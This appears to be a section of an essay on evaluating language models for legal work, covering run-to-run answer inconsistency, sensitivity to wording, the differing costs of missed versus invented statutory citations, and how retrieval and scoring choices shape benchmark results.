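Someone who relies on a model usually asks a question once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models would give the same answer if asked again. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise each of their 500 American appeals in three paragraphs on the facts and one paragraph with the best arguments for each side. They changed the names and asked each model which side should win. Each model answered every question 20 times, at the settings that should make its answers vary least.

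Claude 3.5 gave different answers to the same question in 10.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which didn't allow the same settings, did so in 28% of a sample of 50. A legal expert compared pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis, only different weight given to the same arguments.

These questions had divided the judges too, so some inconsistency may be reasonable. *Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly notes that identical questions should get identical answers, but that different lawyers may also answer the same question differently. The instability would probably be much lower on easy questions, and these models date from 2024. Still, a litigant would have reason to complain if the result depended on which run of the program was used.

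Changing the wording can have the same effect. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) gave models several versions of questions about whether a legal term covered a situation. For five of the questions, GPT-4 gave one answer to three versions and the opposite answer to the other two.

An average score hides this instability. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model answers yes-or-no question $i$ correctly on a single try. For $N$ questions,

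$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{chance that two tries disagree} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

Suppose model A gets the same 80% of questions right every time and the other 20% wrong, while model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Both have an expected accuracy of 80%. But if each question is asked twice, model A's two answers always agree, while model B's disagree 32% of the time.

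Neither model is better in every respect. Asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer would raise model B's accuracy to about 94% but would not improve model A's. A consistent model can also be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of the three main models, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance.

Running a whole benchmark several times doesn't show whether a model's individual answers are stable if researchers report only the averages. In the Thai benchmark, the average scores of 13 models changed by at most 0.09 points out of 10 between three runs with a search tool. Changes in the scores on individual questions can cancel out over 1,670 cases, so the ranking may be stable even if many of the answers are not. Researchers could easily fix this by also reporting how often the verdict changes between runs.

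### What different errors cost

F1 can give the same score to answers whose errors have very different consequences. Suppose the court cited two provisions. One model names only one of them, and another names both but adds two that don't exist. Both models have an F1 of 0.67. A lawyer can find the invented provisions by looking them up, but nothing in the first model's answer shows that a provision is missing.

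The cost also depends on who is using the answer. The likely consequences are:

| User | Missed provision | Invented provision | Overlooked issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The parties may point it out, or the losing side may appeal | Court staff can find it if they check | The judgment may leave part of the dispute undecided |
| Lawyer | The client may lose a claim or defence | Quick to find, but embarrassing if it reaches the court | The lawyer may not collect the evidence in time |
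| Litigant without a lawyer | May never learn that the provision exists | May build the whole case on it | May fail to raise a defence that the court won't raise for them |

For a judge or a lawyer, a missed provision is probably worse than an invented one, because an invented one is easier to catch by checking. If a model correctly named every provision on product liability but missed the time limit for suing, the seller in the freezer case could lose by not arguing that the buyer sued too late. Which error is worse is less clear for someone without a lawyer, who may not know where to look up a statute.

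The best models now rarely invent provisions, at least in Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and all of them existed, while Gemini 4 Argon invented one of the 3,692 it cited. Some open-weight models did far worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited. As recently as September 2025, Xu and colleagues found that leading GPT models often cited repealed or non-existent Chinese provisions.

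Models still often miss relevant provisions. With a search tool, the proprietary models in the Thai benchmark found between 69% and 88% of the sections the court had relied on. Low answer scores were linked more strongly to omitting sections than to adding extra ones.

People without lawyers may also ask questions based on a mistaken idea of the law. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models often answered such questions without correcting the mistake, and warned that models could worsen unequal access to legal help. Benchmarks made from court judgments don't test whether a model corrects these mistakes.

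Errors may affect some groups more than others. Hu and colleagues argue that a model can give the right result with sound reasoning and still be unfit for use if, for example, it treats people differently by gender or region. An average score doesn't show these differences, so researchers also need to report results for each group.

### When a low score is misleading

A low score can also understate a model's ability. The court's citations are only one acceptable list of provisions, strict matching gives no credit for nearly correct answers, and many tests don't give the model the text of the law. The Thai benchmark gives some idea of how much these factors affect scores.

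GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest citation F1 of the 33 models with a search tool, at only 0.657. The proprietary models found most of the court's sections and lost points mainly for citing others as well. Answers that cited all of the court's sections and at least as many extra ones still scored 0.45 points above the model's average. In these answers, 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's, and the LLM judges seem to have accepted many of these sections as relevant or harmless.

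Letting models search the law also raised the scores of 27 of them by 0.21 to 2.60 points compared with answering from memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, rising from 3.79 to 6.39, the same score it got when given the court's own sections. Six models did slightly worse with the search tool, mostly because they rarely or never used it. A test without retrieval would therefore greatly underrate DeepSeek as part of a legal research system, but would be about right for a model that doesn't search.

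Retrieval is another source of error. Sun and colleagues point out that a relevant document may be out of date or may not support the claim that cites it. The search tool in the Thai tests avoided outdated law by returning only the law in force on the date of the decision. When 13 open-weight models searched the current law instead, they scored 0.47 points lower on cases involving repealed provisions. An ordinary web search has no such date filter, so a model may do worse in use than in the test.
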